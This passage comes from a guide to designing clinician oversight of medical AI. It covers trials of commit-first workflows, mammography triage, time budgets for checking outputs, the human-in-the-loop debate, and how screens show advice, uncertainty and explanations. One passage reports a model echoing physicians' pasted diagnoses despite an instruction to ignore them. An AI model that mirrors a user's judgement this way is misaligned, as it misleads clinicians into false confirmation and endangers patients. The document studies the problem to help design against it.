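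Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case independently, then set its diagnoses beside the clinician's, show where they agreed and disagreed, and briefly critique each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians, 39 of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases and scoring came from the 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which access to an ordinary LLM made no significant difference.

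The researchers randomized whole sessions of up to five physicians. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and could use its analysis from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case with their answers, read the AI's response, and revised or kept their answers. Graders did not know which group an answer came from.

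| | Cases scored | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 146 | 75% | not compared |
| AI first | 108 | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI second | 146 | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% | not compared |

Physicians scored higher with the AI whether they used it first or second. The AI-first group scored three percentage points higher than the AI-second group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (1.1 to 16).

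The trial is limited evidence against commit-first workflows because it did not test them in the situation they are intended for, when the AI is wrong. The AI alone scored well above the unaided physicians, and the researchers seeded no errors, so a physician who copied its answers would usually have done well. To test whether committing first protects clinicians, researchers would have to give both groups the same wrong advice. Everett and colleagues did find some harm from advice that came second. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the AI-second cases but fell in 12.

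Some of the gain over conventional resources may also have come from taking a second look, because the 75% baseline came from the AI-second group's own first answers and no group reconsidered its answers without the AI. Everett and colleagues credit the custom instructions for the better result than in 2024, but their physicians were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

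Going first added 57 seconds to the physicians' time per case, a difference that chance could explain. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15% more time per case, and was statistically significant.

Having the clinician go first also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI went second and 3% when it went first. The model had received the physicians' answers along with the case, which sometimes influenced it despite an instruction to disregard them. A physician who pastes in a wrong diagnosis and gets it back may think the AI has confirmed it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes the same feedback loop and suggests recording both judgements before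 either side sees the other's, though it presents this as an untested idea.

Software can run the model on the case alone, store the output and reveal it only after the clinician has committed to an answer. This takes none of her time. Withholding her answer from the model is a stronger safeguard than telling the model to ignore it.

A commit-first workflow can't help much if the clinician's first judgement is poor. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 228 physicians decided how to support patients' circulation in complex written sepsis cases. Without AI advice, they chose the optimal treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions, or 47%. In cases like these, a workflow that makes physicians keep their first answer could do more harm than one that makes them change it too readily.

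Patients seem to prefer that the physician judge first. In the vignette experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at the output only after making an independent assessment. Some said this order reduced the risk of relying too much on the AI.

An AI-first workflow can also include a human check, as when the AI replaces the first radiologist in double reading. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from an AI as when it came from a human. Yet the AI-first workflow led to more recalls, an estimated 20.8% of women compared with 16.8%, and the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

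### Making people think before they accept

Commit-first is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts a quick decision so that the person thinks the case through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

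In one forcing design, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to click a button to see it, and in a third, they waited 30 seconds for it. Comparison groups either worked without AI or immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, they followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. Participants without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer commit-first to a delay.

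Across all the questions, whether the advice was right or wrong, the forcing designs made almost no difference to accuracy (57% correct, compared with 56%). A hospital could see the same pattern, with fewer errors when the tool is wrong but no change in average accuracy. In that case, the extra effort is justified only where accepting a single error does serious harm. Another drawback is that participants tended to do better against wrong suggestions with the systems they liked and trusted less. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. The participants were laypeople choosing food, so the experiment can suggest designs for clinicians but can't predict how well they will work on a ward.

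### Sorting mammograms by risk

In a workflow that sorts by risk, the AI influences how much human attention each case gets. The largest randomized test is MASAI, a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had either standard screening, with two radiologists reading every mammogram, or screening supported by AI. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists in the AI group find suspicious areas.

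Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports earlier results of 29% more detected cancers and 44% less reading work with AI. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble, so researchers also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one. In the final results, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

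The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so this result does not establish the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, the margin the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The software both sorted the examinations and helped radiologists read them, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the sorting.

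At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. The AITIC trial let the software classify low-risk examinations as normal with no human reading, which moves that task to A3. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support (Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* describes the steps). According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial did not show that the recall rate was acceptably close to that of standard reading. Some of the time saved on reading would therefore go to examining the additional women recalled.

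Hospitals can also add AI without saving any time. In the GEMINI study, the software checked mammograms after the human readers had finished. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that this increased cancer detection, but also increased workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The researchers then modelled using the AI as the second reader for some of the same examinations. Workload would have fallen by 44% with one cancer missed or, under a different triage rule, by 37% with none missed. Whether AI saves or adds time thus depends largely on the workflow and the threshold used.

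*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a service that sorted cases with Mirai, a free risk model, to speed up the evaluation of women at high risk rather than to reduce the number of readings.

For now, the evidence favours keeping a radiologist in screening mammography. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies published up to the end of 2025 and concluded that AI is suitable as a second reader and a sorting tool but not as an autonomous replacement. Its accuracy varied so widely between studies that they advise each programme to test it locally first.

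Deferral applies the AITIC idea to uncertainty. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* proposes that an AI decide a defined subset of cases alone and support clinicians with the rest. The safety of this approach depends on whether the AI's uncertainty is high in the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it decides 700 of 1,000 cases alone and gets seven (1%) wrong. Clinicians will review the other 300 carefully, but they won't review the seven the AI got wrong.

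In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists did worse when shown predictions the AI was uncertain about. If that holds elsewhere, a system that defers an uncertain case to a clinician should show the image but hide its prediction.

### A time budget for checking

Any workflow a hospital chooses will take staff time. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* includes time to assess the output among its conditions for effective oversight, and time is the easiest of these to calculate in advance. If a clinician receives 60 outputs in a shift and needs 90 seconds to check each one, checking takes 90 minutes, or 19% of an eight-hour shift. If a commit-first step adds a minute to each case, the total rises to 150 minutes.

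The hospital can then estimate how many errors those 90 minutes of checking would catch. The 60 outputs would include two or three bad ones at the Kenyan trial's rate of about one in 24. A clinician who catches half of them would find one error for about every 70 minutes of checking. That may be worthwhile for chemotherapy doses but not for reminders about routine blood tests.

If a clinician has only 30 minutes to check 60 outputs, she can spend 30 seconds on each or check 20 of them properly. A hospital that launches the tool despite this shortage of time leaves that choice to her, and the shortage may also make her rely more on the tool. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that participants' judgements shifted towards the AI's predictions, and that time pressure made the shift larger.

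When clinicians don't have time to check every output, the best remedy is usually to send fewer. The German screening software, for example, showed its alert only when the radiologist had judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. This happened in a small share of examinations, so radiologists had time to look at each one again. A hospital can also shorten each check by showing the facts the clinician needs beside the output, or give the checking to someone with protected time, such as a ward pharmacist. If none of this is enough, the hospital can lower the tool's level, for example by having it show INR results without preparing orders, or switch the tool off.

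Another option is to let the tool act alone on low-risk tasks while staff check a sample of its outputs. Checking one output in ten would take nine minutes instead of 90. Staff can learn from a sample that the tool is often wrong, but they will miss most individual errors, so sampling suits only tasks where one error does little harm and staff can reverse it.

The budget also has to cover the follow-up work that correct outputs create. In *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* (Becker's Hospital Review), Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health describes an AI that searched a year of MRI scans for possible neurological conditions and found more patients than the team could handle. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care says his organization estimates this demand in advance, for instance by asking how many more cardiologists it would need if software analysed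 every heart ultrasound.

### Is a clinician in the loop a safeguard?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. There is a good case for this, because clinicians can examine the patient, ask questions and stop a wrong action before it does harm.

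Toro-Tobon and his co-authors call the arrangement a flawed solution that moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. Accepting the flag is therefore safer for her, even when it is worse for the patient. More vigilance would not change this, because she has already noticed the disagreement.

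A *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues takes the criticism further. According to Pakenham-Walsh's summary, *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), they see human review as more symbolic reassurance than real protection, partly because clinicians lack the time to question outputs. They add that clinicians in many poorer countries have too many patients for continuous oversight to be realistic.

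Some hospital leaders share these doubts. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine told the Becker's panel that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there are too few people to do the job. Pfeffer thinks that human review of every output is neither feasible nor always necessary, and that people matter most when someone has to act, for example by giving fluids to a patient the AI has flagged as deteriorating. But the person who gives the fluids may not check whether the patient needs them.

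A more radical group would remove the clinician from some decisions. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports an argument by Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla and Ezekiel Emanuel that keeping humans in the loop may worsen clinical performance, because AI alone could outperform physicians who use it. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also says that AI alone can beat humans with the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but notes that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In a survey that eMarketer cites, 99% of physicians said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, though this preference does not show that their review makes care safer.

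Results from live care support a middle position. The German radiologists found cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged "normal", with about 400 conference reviews for each cancer found, and the AI's alerts led them to other cancers that they had first missed. A clinician in the loop is a safeguard but catches only some errors, and a hospital has to measure how many.

AMIA, the American association for medical informatics, proposes to keep the clinician's review and add other checks around it. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* argues that "clinician checks output" is not enough, because a clinician has limited information during any one encounter. It describes four loops, each of which needs people with the right expertise and the power to change something:

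- In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to build the tool and refine it.
- In the clinical loop, the clinician accepts, modifies or overrides an output for a particular patient.
- In the governance loop, the institution decides which tools to deploy, on what evidence and with which trade-offs.
- In the learning loop, staff monitor the tool's performance, audit its accuracy and fairness, and manage updates.

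The loops catch different errors. A doctor who sees one bad warfarin recommendation can refuse it, but she can't tell that the tool gives the same bad advice to every patient with kidney disease. An audit can reveal that pattern, though too late for the patients already harmed. For tasks at A0 to A2, the audit adds to the clinician's review. At A3 the clinician doesn't do that review, so the hospital has to rely on limits and monitoring to protect patients. If the warfarin software changes doses on its own, a committee might cap each change at 10%, and a pharmacist might check every week how many patients had a dangerous INR after an automatic change. The pharmacist would also need the authority to suspend the software the same day she finds a problem.

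## Designing the display of a recommendation

A doctor can refuse a bad warfarin recommendation only if she notices that it is bad, and that depends largely on what the screen shows with it. The screen may show alternatives, the patient data the tool used, any missing or old inputs, the uncertainty, the reasons, the sources, and a warning that nobody has tested the tool on patients like this one. Each item takes up space and reading time, so a useful test is whether it would look different if the advice were wrong. The date of a blood result meets this test because it can show that the advice is based on an out-of-date value. The software can print a line such as "based on a comprehensive review of the record" above any advice, so that line doesn't help the doctor notice a bad recommendation.

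### The recommendation and its alternatives

"Reduce the weekly dose by 10%" is easier to check than "consider adjusting the dose", because the clinician can compare it with the dose she had in mind. Listing alternatives also helps her check her own plan, since she can see what counts against it if it is listed, and if it isn't, either she or the tool has overlooked something. But a list of four drugs looks complete even when the right answer is a fifth drug or no drug.

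Displaying alternatives helps only if clinicians read them. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) observed 12 US clinicians working through two cases based on real records, with an LLM available. In one case, a lung transplant patient with pneumonia, poor kidney function and a severe penicillin allergy needed a new antibiotic. The clinicians used the LLM to look up facts, such as doses and contraindications, in 86% of encounters, and they scanned the answer for a keyword or a number in 70%. One clinician stopped reading at the dosing information, although the answer also covered alternative treatments.

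The researchers also showed clinicians 14 other ways to display advice. One design gave each antibiotic a card listing its safety for the kidneys, how well it reaches the lungs and what guidelines recommend, with a red warning on a drug that does not work in the lungs. Another drew the decision as a tree that showed where each drug was ruled out. Clinicians liked both, because they could compare the options at a glance or trace the reasoning. They disliked designs that made them zoom or open layers, and they thought spoken advice would work badly because they could not skim it. These are the preferences of a few people, and the study did not measure whether any design led to better decisions.

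Changing how clinicians asked for advice may also have helped. In the second phase, five clinicians each wrote a note to a specialist and used it as the prompt. As in a commit-first workflow, they had to set out the problem before seeing any advice. They checked whether the reply had captured the main problem, and one objected to the order of its steps. The first phase had different participants, so the note may not explain the difference between phases, but the idea is easy to test because clinicians already write such notes.

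### Patient data, missing data and old data

Input values are often the quickest thing for a clinician to check. If the screen shows each value with its time and source, she can see at once that a weight of 7 kg is wrong for an adult, or that a kidney test was done before the operation. A display that lists everything in the record, instead of the values the model received, misleads her because she will assume that an allergy shown beside the advice was factored into it.

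Missing values are harder to spot, because many models can't run with gaps and the software fills them in. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AICare, and was written by several of its developers. Hospitals in China use AICare to estimate the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman pregnant with more than one baby will give birth early. When the developers prepared the data, they filled gaps by methods such as carrying the patient's last result forward or inserting the median value.

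Suppose a patient's potassium was 4.1 on Monday and nobody has measured it since. If the system carries the last value forward, the model still receives 4.1 on Thursday. If nobody has ever measured her albumin, a blood protein, a system that fills gaps with typical values gives the model a typical patient's albumin. The old potassium value can make her look more stable than she is, the typical albumin value can make her look more ordinary, and on the screen either could pass for a measurement. One obstetrician in the AICare study was able to question how the system filled gaps in its data because the screen showed that the system depended on that data.

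When the system fills in a missing value, a short label can say so, such as "not measured since Monday; 4.1 carried forward". If the missing value could change the advice, the screen can also state the value at which the advice would change. Zhu and colleagues plan a related feature that would let doctors alter a laboratory value and see how the predicted risk changes.

Some facts never reach the model, such as the swelling and subtle changes in a patient's mental state that a resident mentioned in the study by Zhu and colleagues. A fixed line such as "examination findings not included" is accurate, but clinicians will probably stop reading it because it looks the same on every patient's screen.

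### Uncertainty

A percentage beside a recommendation may be the patient's chance of an event or the chance that the advice is right, and a clinician has to guess which if it has no label. The screen may also show a range around the number.

The range around a risk estimate matters most when it includes the risk at which the clinician would act differently. Suppose a hospital starts a treatment at a risk of 10%. An estimate of 18% with a range of 12% to 26% supports treatment because the whole range is above 10%. An estimate of 12% with a range of 5% to 24% leaves the decision open, and another test may be more useful than the estimate. The range usually reflects only the model's statistical uncertainty, so it does not account for input errors such as a blood pressure taken from another patient.

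Clinicians disagree about whether they want such numbers. In the study by Rahdari and colleagues, one said, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence", because it did not match any decision that clinician makes. Others asked for a plain yes or no. Yet the design they received most favourably gave each antibiotic a numeric score, with 99 for linezolid. Perhaps the clinicians objected mainly to numbers that left the choice open. If so, that should worry designers, because 99 looks like near-certainty but only measures how well the drug matched the tool's criteria.

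Intensive care staff in Australia were more interested in uncertainty. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses. Six of the 14 wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased, and one suggested confidence intervals. Their preferences aren't evidence that the numbers improve decisions. A randomized trial registered at UCSF is designed to test this by adding 95% confidence intervals to AI predictions about patients with chest pain or breathlessness. Meanwhile, a screen can at least show the risk alongside the usual threshold for treatment, for example "Risk 12% (range 5% to 24%); treatment usually starts at 10%".

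### A traffic light from three models

A colour is quicker to read than a range. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a traffic light alongside other cues in a randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in LLM use worked through six written cases and could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, as well as a numeric rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

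That is about half of the 14.0-point drop that seeded errors caused among physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, though the two trials used different models and made different comparisons.

The trial's registry record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva gives the planned rules for the colours. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the three ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Averaging can hide disagreement between the models. If the benchmark accuracy is 85%, ratings of 100, 100 and 60 average about 87 and produce an orange light, even though one rating is far lower than the others. Showing the lowest rating as well would reveal the disagreement.

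The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The 7.6-point gain is also an average across cases with sound and flawed advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each of them, but some of it may have come from physicians accepting sound advice more readily. The trial also can't separate the effect of reminding physicians to think from the effect of giving them a second opinion, because the colour was based on three models' assessments of each recommendation. A third group, with colours assigned at random, would show how much of the gain came from those assessments.

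The second opinion was not fully independent, because GPT-5.1 rated advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had also planted the errors. A model may detect a planted error more easily than its own mistake, so the light might protect less well against the errors an LLM makes in ordinary use.

When the light is green for a wrong recommendation, three models appear to agree with it, so the physician has less reason to check it. The planned design kept a standard safety warning even when the light was green, but a warning that appears with every colour can't help her tell good advice from bad.

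Whether the light helps overall depends on how often wrong recommendations get a green light. Suppose clinicians catch half of all wrong recommendations without a light. With one, they catch 80% of those marked red or orange but only 20% of those marked green. If a quarter of the wrong recommendations get a green light, clinicians catch 65% overall. If half do, they catch 50%, the same as without the light. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor what share of wrong recommendations get a green light. It should not assume that the share is small, since different models can make the same mistake. Showing only warnings would avoid the explicit endorsement, although clinicians might come to treat the absence of a warning as approval.

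### Reasons and sources

Designers mostly use four kinds of explanation, and clinicians can check different things with each.

*Feature contributions* divide a prediction among its inputs. In the simplest version they add up:

predicted risk = average risk + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

A display can list how much each measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk. If the average risk is 10%, a high lactate might add 8 percentage points and a fast pulse 5, while a normal blood pressure subtracts 3, giving 20%. The clinician can check the measurements against the patient. But the contributions describe the model's calculation, not the disease. If someone entered another patient's fast pulse by mistake, the list would still show it as a reason, because the model did use it in the calculation.

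Many explanation methods only approximate a complex model after it has made its prediction, and two methods can give different reasons for the same output. In interviews, Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians alerts from a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For one patient, one method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, while the other didn't include it among its three factors. The clinicians were largely unconcerned as long as the alert was right. One pointed out that doctors, too, often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. Their view is reasonable if the alert only prompts them to examine the patient. But the researchers had chosen only correct alerts, and at the bedside a clinician doesn't yet know whether an alert is correct.

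A *heat map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. It can help a radiologist notice that the model has responded to a label at the edge of the X-ray instead of the lungs, but it doesn't show what the model detected in the coloured area. For example, a bright patch over the lower right lung is consistent with pneumonia, fluid or a tumour.

*Similar cases* are past patients whose data resemble this patient's, shown with their diagnoses or outcomes. The clinician can judge whether they resemble her patient in ways that matter. But the software's measure of similarity may include age and blood results while omitting the one fact that sets this patient apart. Past outcomes also depend on the treatment those patients received.

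An *LLM rationale* is the easiest to read but may have little connection with how the system reached its answer. In AICare, one model calculates the risk and a separate LLM turns the results into a paragraph. The developers instructed the LLM to keep strictly to the evidence supplied, but a chief physician pointed out that the text had flagged "digestive system disease" when its value in the data was zero. Zhu and colleagues recommend linking each statement to the data behind it, so that readers can find such contradictions quickly.

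Rationales often come with sources. A clinician can check whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether it applies to her patient. The last check matters even when the source passes the first two, because a guideline for most adults may be wrong for someone who is pregnant or has kidney failure. A busy clinician can do all this with a dated link to the exact passage, but not with a link to a 90-page guideline. According to earlier research that Rahdari and colleagues cite, clinicians find an LLM-based tool more trustworthy when its answers include citations. That trust is justified only if the citations pass these checks, and few clinicians will have time to open them all. Zhu and colleagues advise designers to suppress the text when a search finds no specific evidence for an answer.

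### When a plausible reason comes with a wrong answer

Clinicians can detect an error from the stated reason only if wrong recommendations tend to come with worse reasons than right ones. Suppose clinicians would find the reason plausible for 95% of right recommendations and 90% of wrong ones. If 4.2% of recommendations are bad, as with red alerts in the Kenyan trial, a plausible reason lowers the chance that a recommendation is bad only to 4.0%. An implausible reason raises it to about 8%, so the recommendation is still probably right. With an LLM, the two percentages may be close, because it can write a fluent rationale for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

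In a 2023 experiment with models that are now old, one kind of explanation gave clinicians little help. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations based on the image and 231 saw the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. The diagnostic accuracy figures below are from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

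| AI prediction | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations reduced that loss by at most 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations may have helped so little partly because two thirds of the participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

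Later tests have not shown image explanations to be much more useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it may have come from another look at the scan, since the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence.

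The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trust, but a survey can't show whether the maps improved their decisions. In another, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to see one of three kinds of explanation. The group that saw counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, scored highest on measures of understanding and trust.

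Some favourable results come from tests that could not have revealed harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. An explanation that simply made people more willing to agree would raise their accuracy in such a test but lower it when the advice was wrong.

In a study of insulin dosing, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons in ten cases so that they no longer fitted the recommended dose, without telling the clinicians. Hospitals could run the same test before buying a tool. If clinicians are just as confident in the advice with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the reasons are persuading them without helping them judge the advice.

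Explanations may work better with a step that makes clinicians stop and use them. *From Confidence to Checking* (Farahmandazad and Yoo, 2026) proposes an experiment on explanations and cognitive forcing functions in cases where the clinician and the AI disagree.

### Patients the tool was not tested on

AICare's obstetric model was trained on data from women who were pregnant with more than one baby, 54% of whom gave birth early. A woman carrying a single baby is at much lower risk, so the model's estimate for her could be far too high. Her data could all be correct and the listed reasons could look sensible, so a warning may be the only sign on the screen that the estimate is wrong.

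To be useful, the warning has to name the mismatch. A clinician who reads "Tested only in twin and other multiple pregnancies; this record shows one baby" can tell what is wrong and whether it matters. A warning such as "Use with caution in some populations" leaves her to work out whether her patient belongs to one of them. If a mistake could do serious harm, withholding the recommendation is safer than showing it with a warning.

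The absence of a warning can also mislead clinicians, because the software can compare only the facts in the record. It may check age and diagnosis separately and miss an unusual combination of the two. Testing a tool on a broad population does not guarantee that it is equally accurate for every group, so the warning should also cover groups for which the tool has performed worse. Designers have to keep these warnings specific to avoid adding to alert fatigue.

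### How much to show at once

The AICare study tested a screen that combined a curve of the patient's risk over time, a list of inputs ranked by importance, text written by an LLM and a comparison with other patients. Sixteen physicians, nurses and trainees each assessed ten past cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same record. With AICare, their average rating of mental workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100, and their confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5.

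Accuracy did not clearly improve. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for the eight participants at one hospital, who were right in 72.5% of cases with AICare and 62.5% without it. That is 29 of 40 judgements instead of 25, a difference well within chance. The three junior clinicians among them got nine of 15 right with AICare and 11 of 15 without it, but these are too few judgements to show harm. The participants became more confident, but there is no good evidence that they became more accurate. The lower workload may be due to the charts in AICare rather than the AI, since the static summary had no charts.

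In screen recordings from 12 participants, the nine senior clinicians inspected more points on the risk curve and moved between the charts more often than the three juniors. If this holds in larger groups, junior clinicians make less use of an interactive explanation even though they have less experience to rely on.

Several participants found the charts cluttered when many measurements overlapped. Zhu and colleagues suggest showing the risk trend and the three main factors first, with the rest available on request. Half of the intensive care staff interviewed by Rahman and colleagues wanted explanations to be short and optional, but the clinicians in the study by Rahdari and colleagues disliked having to open layers. None of the three studies compared errors between layered and full displays. A sensible compromise is to keep anything that could reverse the decision in view, such as an old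 result or an assumed value, and to put background detail behind a click.

### One screen, before and after

A woman taking warfarin for a mechanical heart valve comes to a clinic for a dose check. The screen shows a green banner with the words "Reduce weekly dose by 10%" and "AI confidence 94%". Below it is the sentence "After comprehensive analysis of this patient's profile, a lower dose is advised to reduce bleeding risk." A bar chart ranks INR, age and time on treatment by importance, and a link marked "Guidelines" opens a long document.

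The reason is plausible because her INR is 3.4 and the tool aims for 2.0 to 3.0. But her heart surgeon at another hospital set a target of 2.5 to 3.5 because of the valve, and nothing on the screen would help the doctor notice this. Her INR is therefore within her target range, and a lower dose could put her at risk of a clot.

| Bad screen | Corrected screen | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
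| "Reduce weekly dose by 10%" on a green banner | "Suggested: reduce from 35 mg to 31.5 mg a week. Alternative: keep 35 mg and repeat the INR", in a neutral colour | The doctor can compare actual doses with her own plan, and the colour no longer endorses one of them. |
| INR shown only as a bar in a chart | "INR 3.4, measured 6 days ago. Earlier results: 3.2, 3.3" | She can see that the result is old and that her INR has been steady. |
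| No target range | "Target 2.0 to 3.0 assumed. No target found in the record" | An assumption no longer passes for a fact about the patient. |
| "AI confidence 94%" | "If the upper limit of the target is 3.4 or higher, the suggestion changes to: keep 35 mg" | The percentage did not help her decide. The new line shows which input the advice depends on. |
| "After comprehensive analysis of this patient's profile…" | "INR is 0.4 above the upper limit of the assumed target" | She can check this reason against two numbers on the same screen. |
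| Link to a long guideline | Link to the paragraph on dose changes, with its date and the patients it covers | She can find out in a few seconds whether it applies. |
| No warning about the population | "Tested only in patients who take warfarin for atrial fibrillation. Reason for treatment not found in this record" | She knows the reason for treatment, and the software does not. |

If the record had listed the valve, the software should have withheld its dose recommendation. The record does not list it, so the software cannot account for it, but the doctor can ask the patient about her operation and the INR target her surgeon set. The doctor keeps the dose at 35 mg, repeats the INR because the last one is six days old, and enters the correct target so that the next recommendation will use it.

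## Setting alert thresholds and alert volume

The doctor in the warfarin clinic saw the recommendation because she had opened the record to check a dose. But a sepsis score can change every 15 minutes, and nobody has time to watch it for every patient on a ward. The software therefore has to send alerts, and the hospital has to choose their settings.

### From a score to an alert

Besides the threshold, the hospital chooses four settings: who receives the alert, when in the patient's stay the software may send it, how soon the software may repeat it, and whether the alert interrupts work or waits in a list. Two hospitals with the same model and threshold can therefore create very different work for their staff. One might send the doctor a pop-up for every high score, while the other adds the patient to a list that a nurse reviews twice a shift.

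Small mistakes in these settings can produce far too many alerts. Korom and colleagues report that Penda Health's engineers found a loop while testing AI Consult, its LLM tool for clinical officers in Kenya. Acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of whatever the officer was still typing, and the unfinished note could then produce another red alert, repeating the cycle. The engineers removed the loop.

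### The first Epic model, per 1,000 admissions

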